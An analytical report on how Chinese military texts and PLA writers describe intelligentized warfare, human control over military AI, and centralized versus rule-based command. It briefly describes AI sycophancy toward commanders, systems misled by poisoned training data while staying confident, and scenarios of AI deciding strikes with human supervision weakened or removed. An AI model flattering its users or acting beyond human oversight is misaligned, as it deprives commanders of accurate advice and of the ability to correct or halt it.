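# How Chinese Military Strategists and Official Documents Describe Intelligentized Warfare

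## What is intelligentized warfare, and which Chinese texts describe it?

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the Chinese military's term for war in which artificial intelligence shapes sensing, command, weapons and support. Most of the theorists who use the term write for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party. They place it third in a sequence, after mechanized and informatized warfare. Intelligentization has also been a directive from China's leadership since October 2017, when Xi Jinping, who leads both the Party and the military, told the Party congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization."

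The sequence depends on the Chinese idea of a "form of war" (战争形态). *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (Dahm 2020) explains this as the changing character of war, a judgement about the objective conditions under which armies fight now and will fight later. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021), a study for the US research organization CNA, traces the three forms through Chinese sources. Mechanized warfare, which prevailed for much of the twentieth century, replaced human strength with machines. Planners cared about how far and how fast a platform could move and how much its ammunition could destroy. Informatized warfare (信息化战争) took shape from the 1990s. In this form, the network that joins the platforms matters more than any one of them, and a force wins by collecting information and denying it to the enemy. Intelligentized warfare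 builds on this by giving AI some of the work that staff used to do with the help of information systems.

In practice the stages overlap. China's defense ministry said in November 2020 that the PLA had "basically achieved mechanization" and had made significant progress in informatization, so it was starting the third stage before finishing the second. PLA writers also use a broader term, military intelligentization (军事智能化), for all military uses of AI, in peacetime and war. English translations use both "intelligentized" and "intelligent", and both "informatized" and "informationized"; quotations here keep the wording of the translation quoted.

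### How the idea grew

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Within weeks the journal *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for military command and decision-making. The match was relevant to command because staff officers' work is planning, and a program had planned better than a master of the game. In January 2019 Li Minghai was still citing the match in *PLA Daily* (解放军报), the military's official newspaper, as evidence that neural networks can make strategic decisions.

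Chinese discussion of intelligentized warfare predates the AlphaGo match by at least two months, since Pang Hongliang wrote about it in *PLA Daily* in January 2016. Chinese officers were also watching the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy of the time for keeping the American lead through AI and autonomous systems. Dahm finds that they often cite it to show how far behind the PLA is. The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* ("Digitization"), an early English-language account published in June 2017, four months before Xi's congress speech, reported that the PLA's highest levels already hoped to benefit from a shift from informatized to intelligentized ways of fighting. It also reported that a new research institute had opened in late 2016, with PLA support, to work on robotics, unmanned systems and "military brain science".

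### Which texts carry authority

Dahm warns that Western analysts must distinguish the central leadership's guidance from the debate below it. Leaders' speeches and state documents are the most authoritative public texts because they commit the Party and the government. They include Xi's reports to Party congresses, the State Council's 2017 AI development plan and the 2019 defense white paper. The most important document is the "military strategic guidelines" (军事战略方针), which function as China's military strategy. The Central Military Commission, the Party's top military body, sets these guidelines and has not released them in recent years.

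The best-known textbooks share the title *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学). Joel Wuthnow, a researcher at the US National Defense University, calls them "doctrinal teaching materials" in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. He says they are not doctrine as such, but their writers probably had access to the guidelines and other closed documents, and earlier editions have been used in courses for senior colonels and above. *In Their Own Words*, a translation series from the China Aerospace Studies Institute in the United States, ranks the 2020 edition higher, calling it "a capstone document" on current strategy. Wuthnow's description is safer, because the book is good evidence of what senior officers learn but weaker evidence of what the PLA has decided to do.

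Signed articles carry the least authority. According to Dahm, publication in *PLA Daily* brings tacit endorsement from the military establishment, but the articles are "far from authoritative guidance". Some are also factually unreliable. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found one writer, Lu Shaode, citing unnamed media to claim that American forces had used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make Iraqi insurgents surrender, and that Russia had a "zombie gun".

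The 2013 and 2020 textbooks, both titled *Science of Military Strategy*, come from different institutions. The Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest research institute, published its version in 1987, 2001 and 2013. The PLA's National Defense University, which trains senior commanders, published its own in 1999 and 2015, and revised the 2015 text in 2017 and August 2020. Differences between the 2013 and 2020 books may therefore reflect the different institutions as much as change over time. Wuthnow's comparison of the 2017 and 2020 revisions is a better guide to change over time.

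Most foreign readers of the 2020 book use an English translation that the China Aerospace Studies Institute's automated translation engine produced and people then edited. The translation is good enough for following an argument, but it is a poor basis for a claim that depends on one word, such as whether a weapon is "smart", "intelligent" or "intelligentized".

### The texts from 2013 to 2020

The 2013 book covers unmanned and intelligent weapons in about two pages (97 and 98) of its fourth chapter and does not set out a doctrine of AI warfare. It appeared three years before the AlphaGo match and four before Xi's instruction. This fits Wuthnow's remark in China Brief that PLA analysts had studied such technologies for many years but as late as 2020 had "only just begun" to address them in authoritative teaching materials.

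The Chinese government addressed the subject in July 2019 in the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), a white paper intended to help "the international community better understand China's national defense." In the official English version, war is evolving toward informatized warfare, and "intelligent warfare is on the horizon." The sentence follows a list of technologies that armed forces were adopting: AI, quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things. It describes a global trend without defining the new form of war or announcing a Chinese program. The Diplomat's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019) connects the sentence with the previous white paper, from 2015, in which the government described the worldwide revolution in military affairs as "proceeding to a new stage." Researchers at NIDS,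 the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, thought that the sentence "hints at" an awareness of a new form of war, and the wording supports little more than that.

The translation of this sentence is disputed. Dahm argues that the official English is misleading because the Chinese (战争形态加速向信息化战争演变) describes an evolution *in* informatized warfare rather than a movement towards it. The grammar does not favor his reading, since 向……演变 ordinarily means "evolve towards", and The Diplomat also translates it that way. The official translation does, however, omit the word 加速, "accelerating". The second half of the sentence, 智能化战争初现端倪, more literally means that the first signs of intelligentized war have appeared. In 2019, then, the Chinese government was saying that armies were still moving towards informatized war, and that intelligentized war was only beginning to appear.

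The August 2020 textbook goes further, with a section on military AI on pages 174 to 177, in the ninth chapter, which covers struggle in new domains. A team under Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, deputy commandant of the National Defense University, drafted the 452-page, 25-chapter book. In the AI section, Xiao's team describes military AI as "still in its infancy", discusses AI's roles in military affairs and the character of the international competition over it, using foreign examples as evidence, and offers some advice on catching up.

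The rest of the book also refers to intelligentization, and Wuthnow's comparison in China Brief shows that many of these references were new. Most of the chapters on the individual services now list it as a requirement for building up forces. The navy chapter covered mechanized and informatized systems in the 2017 text, and the revision added a need for research on "intelligentized equipment". A new chapter on joint logistics includes unmanned and intelligentized support. According to the postscript, the book was revised at least partly because strategy had to adapt to a "major trend" in which the form of war was shifting from informatization to intelligentization.

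### A break with older strategy, or an extension of it?

Readers disagree about how significant these additions are. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, sees "a decisive doctrinal turn" and argues that the 2020 book presents intelligentized warfare as the dominant paradigm of future conflict and makes AI, autonomy, big data and cognitive operations essential to China's strategic outlook. Mayer cites the book without page numbers, so readers have to look for the supporting passages themselves. The postscript provides the best support for this interpretation. If the form of war is shifting, and the drafters revised their textbook to keep up, it is reasonable to conclude that they expect the new form to prevail one day.

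The chapters on how to fight, however, give intelligentization a smaller role. Chapter 10, on war planning, has a new section on the characteristics of "informationized local wars", which states on page 185 that the "intelligentized features" of these wars are becoming steadily more apparent. This phrase treats intelligence as a feature that an informationized war may have to a greater or lesser degree. Chapter 13 announces a change in the "basic operational form", the dominant pattern of modern fighting to which the PLA may need to adapt, from "integrated joint operations" to "multi-domain integrated joint operations". The new name refers to closer coordination across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and the cognitive domain, and does not mention AI. Wuthnow, who compared the texts chapter by chapter for China Brief, concludes that the 2020 revision is "not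 a fundamental rethinking" of Chinese strategy.

Mayer's claim therefore overstates the book's position. Xiao's team treats intelligentization as where warfare is heading and as a requirement for equipment, but it still prepares officers to plan informatized war. The team also considers the technology to be in its infancy, so it could hardly be the dominant paradigm already.

Two months before the textbook appeared, Dahm had argued for continuity on other grounds. The PLA's established plan for defeating a strong opponent has two steps. The PLA would first disable the enemy's information networks through physical, cyber, electronic and other attacks, because information binds a modern force together. It would then destroy the separated pieces with long-range precision weapons, though there may be little need for this if the first step succeeds. AI is a tool for carrying out this existing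 plan. Military networks are becoming too large and complex for people to analyze in real time, and the other side will probably use AI to manage its own, so the PLA would also need AI to find the nodes whose loss would paralyze the whole network. Dahm contrasts this with American writers on military AI, who tend to think first of autonomous weapons and lethal attack.

Dahm also sees a parallel with 2002, when a Chinese government white paper declared that the form of war was moving toward informatization. Military writers argued about this for years, and their debate produced a doctrine. The 2019 sentence resembles the one from 2002, and in Dahm's view the PLA was then starting the same process again.

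Dahm concedes that some Chinese writers have begun to treat intelligentization as a separate, if aspirational, stage of development. The two readings are partly about different things. In the Chinese texts, the target remains the enemy's information and the judgements based on it. Writers who expect a break with the past expect a change in who or what does the thinking, and this view is much clearer in signed articles than in the white paper or the textbook.

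### What the article writers expect

Pollpeter and Kerrigan made the most systematic early survey of those articles. They searched Chinese media for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" from 18 October 2017, the day of Xi's congress speech, to 1 December 2020, and coded the resulting 52 articles by theme. The articles came from six outlets, with *PLA Daily* accounting for 69 percent. Writers affiliated with the Academy of Military Sciences produced over a quarter of them. The outlets are newspapers rather than research journals, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that contributors often treat technical questions only briefly. The search terms also favor people who had already adopted the vocabulary, so the survey might miss officers who thought the idea premature.

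Most of the 52 articles do not define intelligentized warfare, and the survey found no consensus on a definition. In November 2019, Xu Jinhua, Huang Heqing and Yuan Yi offered one of the few definitions, "the extensive use of AI in various fields of military construction". "Construction" is the usual translation of a Chinese word for building up forces. They add that AI serves to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". This definition describes a program of modernization and gives no test for whether a particular war is intelligentized.

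The writers agree more on what intelligentized warfare will involve. In 31 of the articles, they discuss data, algorithms or computing power, and several expect war to become a contest between algorithms. They all expect fewer people on the battlefield and unmanned systems as the main force, but they differ on how large that force will be. Some expect swarms of thousands of cheap machines that exhaust an enemy's expensive defenses, while others think AI will let smaller and fewer units do what large ones did before. Many also emphasize cognitive warfare (认知战), the effort to influence what an enemy perceives and decides, for instance by falsifying the data its commanders and machines depend on. This is close to the older aim of information control that Dahm describes.

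Their reasoning about the pace of war starts from the OODA loop, the American strategist John Boyd's account of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Informatization sped up the flow of information around the loop, and they argue that AI speeds up every step. In their account, sensors in several domains organize themselves and give earlier warning, algorithms turn raw data into usable intelligence, and command systems cut decision time from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds. The nanosecond figure is rhetoric, because light travels only about thirty centimeters in that time, too short a distance for two separate weapons to share a decision.

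Several of the writers conclude that speed favors whoever moves first. Chong Zhiqiang calls the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war and expects intelligentized warfare to strengthen it. Wang Ronghui argues that autonomous systems are stealthy, can spread over a wide area and can lie in ambush, so a military could put them in place long before it needed them and then attack by surprise. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion of how such a strike might escalate a conflict, which they contrast with other PLA writings that stress strategic stability. They suggest that the PLA may seek a first-mover advantage against the United States. That possibility is worth planning for, but a handful of newspaper articles is weak evidence of an army's intentions.

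Chinese writers disagree about whether intelligentized warfare will make war more likely. Some expect governments to go to war more easily because using robots instead of soldiers saves money and lives. Cheap and effective systems could also let weaker countries "even the odds" against stronger ones and give terrorists new means of attack. A few writers argue that AI-enabled weapons may become as destructive as nuclear weapons in societies closely connected by AI and the Internet of Things, and that states will then act to restrain these weapons. Zhao Yun and Zhang Huang make both arguments in a July 2018 article.

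### The leadership's current line

In his report to the 2022 Party congress, Xi returned to the subject with more specific demands, calling on the PLA to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces." Later articles explained the phrase. *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024), for example, appeared in a series in the newspaper *People's Navy* that was meant to help naval personnel understand what Xi's words implied. Such writing has also spread beyond newspapers. For a study of the PLA's direction as of mid-2025, RAND (2026) collected more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated academic journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025. The study describes intelligentization as a top priority of Xi's.

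The latest statement dates from 30 July 2026, when Xi addressed a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading body, two days before the PLA's anniversary. According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for further development of the "network information system", in order to "gradually establish an intelligent military system." In November 2020 the defense ministry had described building such systems as a trend in world military affairs, whereas Xi set it as a task for the PLA. He also kept some of the vocabulary of informatized warfare, which is where the term "network information system" comes from. He gave no date for the intelligent military system, and the year he mentioned, 2027, applies to the goals for the PLA's centenary.

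## How much control do the sources want humans to keep?

Nearly all Chinese military writers want a person to decide whether to start a war, when to end it and whether to use weapons that kill on a large scale. They disagree about whether a person should approve each smaller, faster decision, such as which target to hit next, or only supervise. They describe the levels of human control with three terms that are also common in English. A human is "in the loop" (人在环内) if the system waits for approval before it acts, "on the loop" (人在环上) if it acts without waiting while a person watches and can step in, and "out of the loop" (人在环外) if nobody takes part once it is running.

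### Dividing the work between commander and machine

*PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022), written for NIDS, surveys Chinese writing on command, mostly *PLA Daily* articles from 2018 to 2020. The prevailing view was that people and AI would command together, each making up for what the other lacks. Iida calls this "human-machine collaborative decision making". The Chinese writers used several names for it, which Iida takes as a sign that they had not agreed on how to divide the work.

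In rough outline, the commander first sets the aim of the operation. The machine collects reports from sensors across the force, merges them into one picture and keeps it up to date. It then drafts possible plans and simulates them to compare the likely results. The commander chooses a plan, changes it or rejects them all, and is responsible for the outcome. Units and unmanned systems carry out the plan and send back data, which starts the cycle again.

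Staffs already use computers for some command work. In January 2020, Xu Chunlei, Yang Wenzhe and Hu Jianwen wrote that the command systems of informatized warfare are "external tools of the human brain", while future ones will work as an extension of it. Dong Jianmin argues that the change is needed because people cannot absorb so much fast-changing information, so a commander who relies on their own judgement alone will decide too late. Dong therefore wants a system that analyzes the situation and prompts the commander to decide, without being asked.

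In Iida's summary of their April 2019 article, Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun of the Academy of Military Sciences would let AI decide less on its own at higher levels of command. At the tactical level, AI could select targets and give permission to attack. They want automated systems to hold command authority in air defense, missile defense and network defense, where humans react too slowly. At the campaign level, where commanders plan a series of battles, AI could take over some of the planning and the allocation of resources. At the strategic level it would only assist, however good it became. People would keep control of personnel, of when fighting starts and stops, and of weapons that can cause mass casualties.

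Yuan and colleagues make an exception for tactical actions that are politically sensitive, have special objectives or take place in a complex environment. They say people should command these directly. A war over Taiwan, which the PLA has the most reason to prepare for, would be politically sensitive and complex almost everywhere, so under a strict reading people would make most of the tactical decisions.

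Li Fenglei, of a state missile company's research institute, expects "machine-led warfare", in which people withdraw to the rear to decide strategy and command the campaign while machines fight at the front. Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao expect people and machines to go from being master and servant to being partners. If the PLA adopted both Li's arrangement and Yuan's, few soldiers would be at the front, and people would make few of the decisions there.

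### The case that AI cannot replace the commander

On 31 December 2024, *PLA Daily* published an article on the limits of AI in command. The *South China Morning Post* reported on it in English, and The Star carried that report as *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). According to the report, the article called for AI to work alongside commanders, "enhancing rather than replacing human agency". Under its preferred model, humans would plan and AI would execute. Machines could also analyze data and suggest actions, but the commander would make the final decision.

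The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* gives three reasons for keeping humans in control. AI lacks self-awareness, so it cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for them. It works within the limits of its algorithms and rarely produces anything original, while a commander can adapt to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. Its reasoning is also opaque, and a person who makes the final decision can guard against errors that nobody can trace inside the system.

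The argument about originality depends on what AI can currently do, and other contributors to the same newspaper no longer accept it. In November 2026, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng wrote there that algorithms had approached or surpassed human performance in several combat tasks, including drafting plans. Accountability is a better argument because, however capable AI becomes, an army can punish an officer for a bad decision but not a program. But accountability alone does not give officers control, since they can be formally responsible for a system that acts too fast for them to supervise.

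The 2024 article also cites autonomous missile defense as a case where human operators typically still make the final decision. But missile defense was one of the tasks Yuan and colleagues wanted to hand to AI. Both articles appeared in *PLA Daily*, less than six years apart.

*PLA Daily* nevertheless often publishes support for the commander's authority. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles on AI also increased over those years, from 967 to 2,513, so the share of these with this message rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Among articles that dealt with both AI and command, which roughly tripled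 in number, the share hardly changed. The newspaper has kept repeating the message, but Lim's figures do not show that it now emphasizes it much more.

Lim counted keywords and nearby phrases, and an article could qualify by using expressions such as "human-in-the-loop". An article that mentions human approval only to predict its end might therefore be counted as defending it. The figures are useful for what Lim says they measure, which is how often the newspaper frames the issue in certain ways.

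The same search found that the writers defend the commander in operational terms, such as the battlefield and the chain of command, over twenty times as often as in terms of Party control. Lim warns against overinterpreting this difference, because the PLA does not separate professional responsibility from loyalty to the Party.

*PLA Daily* was still making this argument on 3 December 2026, in an article on how commanders should respond to algorithms. It said they should reaffirm that human wisdom is irreplaceable in decisions about war. According to the article, algorithms are better at calculation and at recognizing patterns, while people understand complex situations, make value judgements and bear the ultimate responsibility.

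The *South China Morning Post* (SCMP) has reported on another *PLA Daily* article, about AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users even when the users are plainly wrong. The article describes sycophancy as a threat to "the quality of command decisions" and to cooperation between people and machines. The case for collaborative decision-making assumes that the commander and the machine will correct each other's mistakes. If the machine defers to the commander's opinion instead, leaving the final decision to the commander can lose much of its value.

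### The expectation that the human role will shrink

A second group of writers expects people to do less as AI improves. In January 2019 Li Minghai described three kinds of "intelligentized decisions". In the simplest, people make the high-level choices that call for some artistry and machines do the calculation. In the next, a "cloud brain" connects scattered units, pools their information and plays the central role in command. The last is the neural-network decision, which Iida summarizes as a strategic decision made "entirely without human involvement". Li thus expected AI to make decisions at the level that Yuan and colleagues, writing three months later, reserved for people.

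A contributor to *PLA Daily* saw the same possibility as a danger, warning in May 2020 that human supervision could weaken greatly or disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions. The article describes a hypothetical, fully automated battlefield where AI quickly finds targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers and plans strikes on them. The opponent has less time to respond and so has more reason to strike first, and a misjudgement in an automated strategic decision could be devastating. Pollpeter and Kerrigan did not find this kind of discussion of escalation in their 52 articles.

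Writers have also tried to hold both views. Zhang (2024), in *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, part of the *People's Navy* series on Xi's congress report, expects new weapon systems to "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model", but also maintains that officers, soldiers and ordinary people will still determine how a war ends. These claims are compatible because one is about the methods of fighting and the other is about the politics of war. But the second would be true even if no person approved individual attacks, so it gives no guidance on how much control people should keep over weapons.

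Sheng, Liang and Song address that question more directly in their *PLA Daily* article of 12 November 2026. They describe a shift from human control to "human-machine symbiosis" (人机共生), in which machines take on situational awareness, data processing and dangerous missions to penetrate enemy defenses, while people concentrate on strategic judgement, risk management and ethical choices. In their account, people move from in the loop to on the loop, and "may" eventually be out of the loop.

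Sheng, Liang and Song write that the person's job changes from operator to "rule designer and final arbiter" (规则设计者和最终裁决者). Wang Ronghui, who argued in April 2019 that machines could not surpass human creativity, had already called people the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare". The description by Sheng, Liang and Song leaves out the role of commander.

Sheng, Liang and Song also propose safeguards, most of them in response to the "black box" problem. Even developers cannot fully explain how some AI systems reach their results, so an army may not notice an error in time, find its cause or establish who is responsible. The three writers want engineers to test each system throughout its service life and to allow its use only if it passes a stability test. They want people to be able to trace how the system produced each result. They also want manual review points in the chain of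 decisions, and they want the system to refer a decision to a person when confidence in its result is low. They fear that highly autonomous offensive weapons will make conflict more likely, and they call for clear "ultimate" human control over military AI.

### Can the two views be combined?

The combination is consistent up to a point. People would stop approving each action, but they would write the rules machines act under and take over the cases that are difficult for the machines. Sheng, Liang and Song also argue that command should work more through rules set in advance than through central control, so their rule designer would have considerable power. All of this fits a system with people on the loop.

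Manual review points and a human final arbiter do not fit a system with people out of the loop. A review point puts a person back in the loop, and an arbiter who cannot intervene while the system runs can only judge the results afterwards. Sheng, Liang and Song could answer that they are predicting this stage, not recommending it, and their use of "may" supports that reading. They also write that greater autonomy calls for more human supervision, and that the last stage is not simply "unmanned". Yet they present the whole evolution as something the PLA must grasp to win future wars, and they do not exclude any kind of decision from the final stage. Dividing decisions by level, as Yuan and colleagues do, would solve much of the problem, because machines could act alone in missile defense, for example, while people kept every strategic decision.

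The rule about low confidence has a different weakness, because it depends on the system detecting its own mistakes. The writers list poisoned training data and attacks that mislead sensors among the dangers to a combat system. An enemy who uses these well will leave the system confident but wrong, so the rule will not bring in a person. It would help more with ordinary ambiguity, such as a blurred image, than with the deliberate deception an army should expect in war.

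Other writers give further reasons to doubt that a machine will request human help when it needs it. A *PLA Daily* article of 5 November 2026 on uncertainty in intelligentized command argues that better sensing and faster computing have made the battlefield more transparent, but that uncertainty remains in every link of the command chain in a more hidden form. If that is right, a confidence score may miss this uncertainty. In June 2026, Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao argued in the same newspaper that a flood of information can create a new kind of fog, and that commanders must practice deciding with incomplete information because they will miss their chance if they wait for a complete picture.

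The need for speed is a problem for all of the safeguards. Sheng, Liang and Song want AI in the decision cycle partly because manual processing has become a bottleneck, and every review point restores some of that delay. A commander with only seconds to review a decision will probably approve whatever the machine proposes. The safeguards would work better when there is time to think, as in campaign planning, than in the fast tactical actions for which Chinese writers most want autonomy.

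Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote about automation in a 2026 issue of *China Military Science*. The Ukrainian news site Internetua, in an August 2026 text that appears to translate a Bloomberg report, says he wants the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data, use algorithms to produce the best plans and use AI to automate decision-making in real time. This is more ambitious than the model in which machines only advise. But the word "automate" has been through at least one translation, and Zhu may have meant that AI should automate the staff work behind a decision. In the same issue, scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology took the more familiar position that algorithms should help commanders process information and develop plans.

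### What China has told other governments

None of these articles commits the Chinese government to a policy. In its written diplomatic positions, the government promises human control but does not require a person to approve every attack. In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, submitted to a UN arms-control conference, China called on states to keep the relevant weapon systems under human control and ensure that people can halt them at any time, which is close to an on-the-loop standard.

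China's July 2022 working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons divides such weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features: it is lethal, it operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn from its surroundings and extend its abilities beyond what people expected. China proposed banning these weapons. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous if it stays under human control and people can suspend it.

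If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing. An army has little reason to build a weapon that it cannot stop and that kills indiscriminately, and any weapon with a working off switch would fall outside the definition. The paper's wording allows for further features, which would narrow the ban even more. Sheng, Liang and Song describe a final stage in which systems learn and evolve by themselves. Such systems would have at least one of the five features and perhaps two, but they could still be acceptable under the Chinese definition as long as someone could switch them off.

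The defense ministry has used stronger language when criticizing the United States. On 11 March 2026, a reporter asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about the US military's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, and about reported pressure on technology companies to allow the military unrestricted use of their AI. Jiang objected to letting AI influence war decisions too much and to giving algorithms the power of life and death. Taken literally, the second objection would rule out Yuan and colleagues' proposal that AI give permission to attack, at least when the attack would kill people. But Jiang was answering a question about another country's conduct and did not set a rule for the PLA.

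After Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, both governments affirmed in their accounts of the meeting that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This written commitment covers one of the decisions that Yuan and colleagues wanted to keep for people, but it does not apply to conventional weapons.

The talks between Xi and President Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026 produced broader, less detailed language. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not explain what these were. China's account called for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control" but did not specifically mention military decisions. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions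 made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026). Bessent's version is the only one that would require human involvement in every military decision made with AI, and its source is an American official.

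## Does AI centralize command or disperse it?

PLA writers expect AI to both centralize and disperse command. Senior commanders would see more of the battle and plan faster, while weapons and small units would make more of the immediate decisions under rules set by higher command. A promise to keep people in control therefore leaves open how high in the chain of command those people are.

### Unified command and the Party

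The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* calls for joint operations under unified command (page 184). Unified command means one headquarters directs the forces of every service involved. Most modern militaries accept this principle, and it does not determine how much a ship's captain or battalion commander may decide alone.

Hsu Wei-hsun (2024), a Taiwanese army colonel, describes the Chinese chain of command in *淺談中共聯合作戰指揮中心體制* ("On the Chinese Communist Joint Operations Command Center System"). The Central Military Commission's joint operations command center is at the top, with Xi as its commander-in-chief. Below it, each regional theater command has its own joint center, which directs the forces in the field. The service headquarters belong to a separate chain that builds and administers those forces but does not lead them in war.

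The textbook also gives the Party a role in wartime command. In China Brief, Wuthnow reports that the 2020 revision added a section on wartime political work (pages 212 to 216). Much of the surrounding chapter could apply to any military, but this section is explicitly about the Party's "thought work" and "organizational work" during PLA operations. Its aims include unifying the thinking of everyone taking part in the war, keeping Party organizations strong, controlling military news and breaking the enemy's resolve. Xiao Tianliang's drafting team argues that psychological warfare and attempts to incite defections have become "increasingly intense" in "informationized and intelligentized" wars and so, in their view, give the Party more reason to watch over its soldiers.

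In the section on military AI, the same team writes that intelligent weapons execute commands with "no discount" (page 176). The phrase probably translates 不打折扣, an idiom that Party officials use to tell subordinates to carry out a decision in full. A weapon cannot defect, lose heart or quietly ignore an order, so it would need none of the persuasion that political officers provide to soldiers. The two passages are in different chapters, however, and the connection between them is an inference. A weapon that follows its program exactly can still attack something its commander wanted to spare, because the order was ambiguous or the software misidentified the target.

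### The case for a stronger center

Ben Noon and Chris Bassler reported in 2021 that Chinese theorists expected AI to strengthen centralized command. Their article for the American defense think tank CSBA, *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, describes a belief that collaboration between people and machines could immeasurably improve the PLA's "centralized decision-making capability". "Battlefield perception systems" would turn targeting data into a set of ideal targets for the commander. Making better and faster decisions would also help PLA leaders dominate opposing commanders psychologically. Noon and Bassler do not name the theorists, and they describe the writings as "not authoritative".

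Headquarters delegate partly because a staff can read only so many reports. Each level of command summarizes what it knows before passing it up, so the general ends up with less detail than the captain on the spot. Headquarters also delegate because a staff can write detailed orders for only so many units. AI that merges sensor reports and drafts plans could weaken both reasons. A general with this system might know more than the captain and so have less need to rely on the captain's judgement.

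Some PLA texts support parts of this argument. A May 2021 *PLA Daily* article compares intelligence networks to nerves that connect scattered sensors, check their reports against one another and give the army a better "brain". Wuthnow notes that the 2020 textbook has another new section, on strategic reconnaissance and early warning, in which Xiao's team calls collecting, processing and distributing intelligence for strategic decisions a "cornerstone of national security".

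The May 2021 article also contains figures that support dispersing command. It says one pass through the OODA loop took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones found and struck targets almost in real time. These figures probably mix different things, such as the planning cycle of a whole air campaign and the time one drone needs for one attack, so they exaggerate the change. But if some attacks do take only seconds, a better picture at headquarters will often arrive too late to matter, because the report has to travel up and the order back down through links that the enemy is trying to cut.

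Noon and Bassler conclude that intelligentization "clearly seeks to build" a highly centralized decision process, which could make the PLA vulnerable. "Clearly" is too strong for 2021, when by their own account the PLA had neither defined intelligentization nor made a formal plan for it. It is even harder to defend now that *PLA Daily* has published a detailed case against central control.

### Rules in place of central control

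Sheng, Liang and Song make that case in their article of 12 November 2026. They describe the command structure of a traditional combat system as a tree, in which information moves up level by level to a central node and instructions move down the same way. They consider this too slow for intelligentized war and want to replace "centralized control" (集中控制) with "empowerment by rules" (规则赋能).

Sheng, Liang and Song propose that commanders do most of their work before the fighting, by setting rules for the whole force. These rules cover when a unit may use its weapons (the rules of engagement), the limits of each unit's authority, and how units coordinate. Within them, a huge number of "micro-decision centers" (微决策中心) work in parallel, each sensing, judging, deciding and acting for itself. Because all the centers follow the same framework, the three expect well-coordinated action to emerge without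 continuous direction, which they call "order within disorder". They also expect the force to be more resilient, presumably because losing a headquarters would no longer paralyze the units below it.

They are describing a future organization. In the first of their three stages, the PLA adds AI without changing its existing structure. The command structure becomes flatter and partly autonomous only when the use of AI passes a critical point. According to Hsu, the PLA's present chain of command still has a tree structure.

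Other writers in the newspaper put more emphasis on the center. A *PLA Daily* article of 18 October 2026 recommends "flexible command" (柔性指挥), with more adaptable headquarters, changeable combat groupings, faster procedures and "dynamic authorization" (动态授权), all conditional on upholding "centralized, unified command". Dynamic authorization suggests that a superior can extend or withdraw a unit's powers as the situation changes. This is compatible with the November proposal, but it leaves the center in control of how much authority a unit has.

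Sheng, Liang and Song argue that combat systems built on advance planning cope badly with drone swarms because swarms are so unpredictable. But the rules of engagement in their November proposal are also a kind of advance planning. They want algorithms to keep learning and updating during a war, which would help, but the article does not explain who may change the rules once fighting has begun. Requiring approval from the top for every change would bring back the old delay whenever the enemy does something new, while letting the micro-decision centers change their own rules might break the common framework that keeps them coordinated.

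A flaw in a rule that every node follows can also produce the same error everywhere at once, whereas one officer's misjudgment of a target affects a single engagement. Sheng, Liang and Song warn that a machine failure could also spread, from a single node through autonomous decisions, until the system collapses. They recommend a web of distributed nodes and an AI monitor that isolates faults quickly.

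### An illustration: 200 requests to fire

Suppose that 200 drones and missile batteries each detect a target at about the same moment and send one officer a request to fire. If the officer reviews the requests in turn and spends 30 seconds on each, the whole queue takes 100 minutes, and most of the targets will have moved or fired by then.

Now suppose the commander has approved rules in advance that allow the systems to fire only inside a certain area, only at certain types of target and only if no civilian vessel is within a set distance. All 200 systems can check their own targets against the rules at the same time. If each check takes one second, the force finishes in about a second.

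The officer made 200 decisions under the first arrangement, whereas under the second the commander made one general decision, perhaps days earlier, and the machines decided whether each target fitted it. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding whether a target fits. Even a seemingly firm limit such as "fire only at warships" depends on what the software classifies as a warship, which engineers and training data determine.

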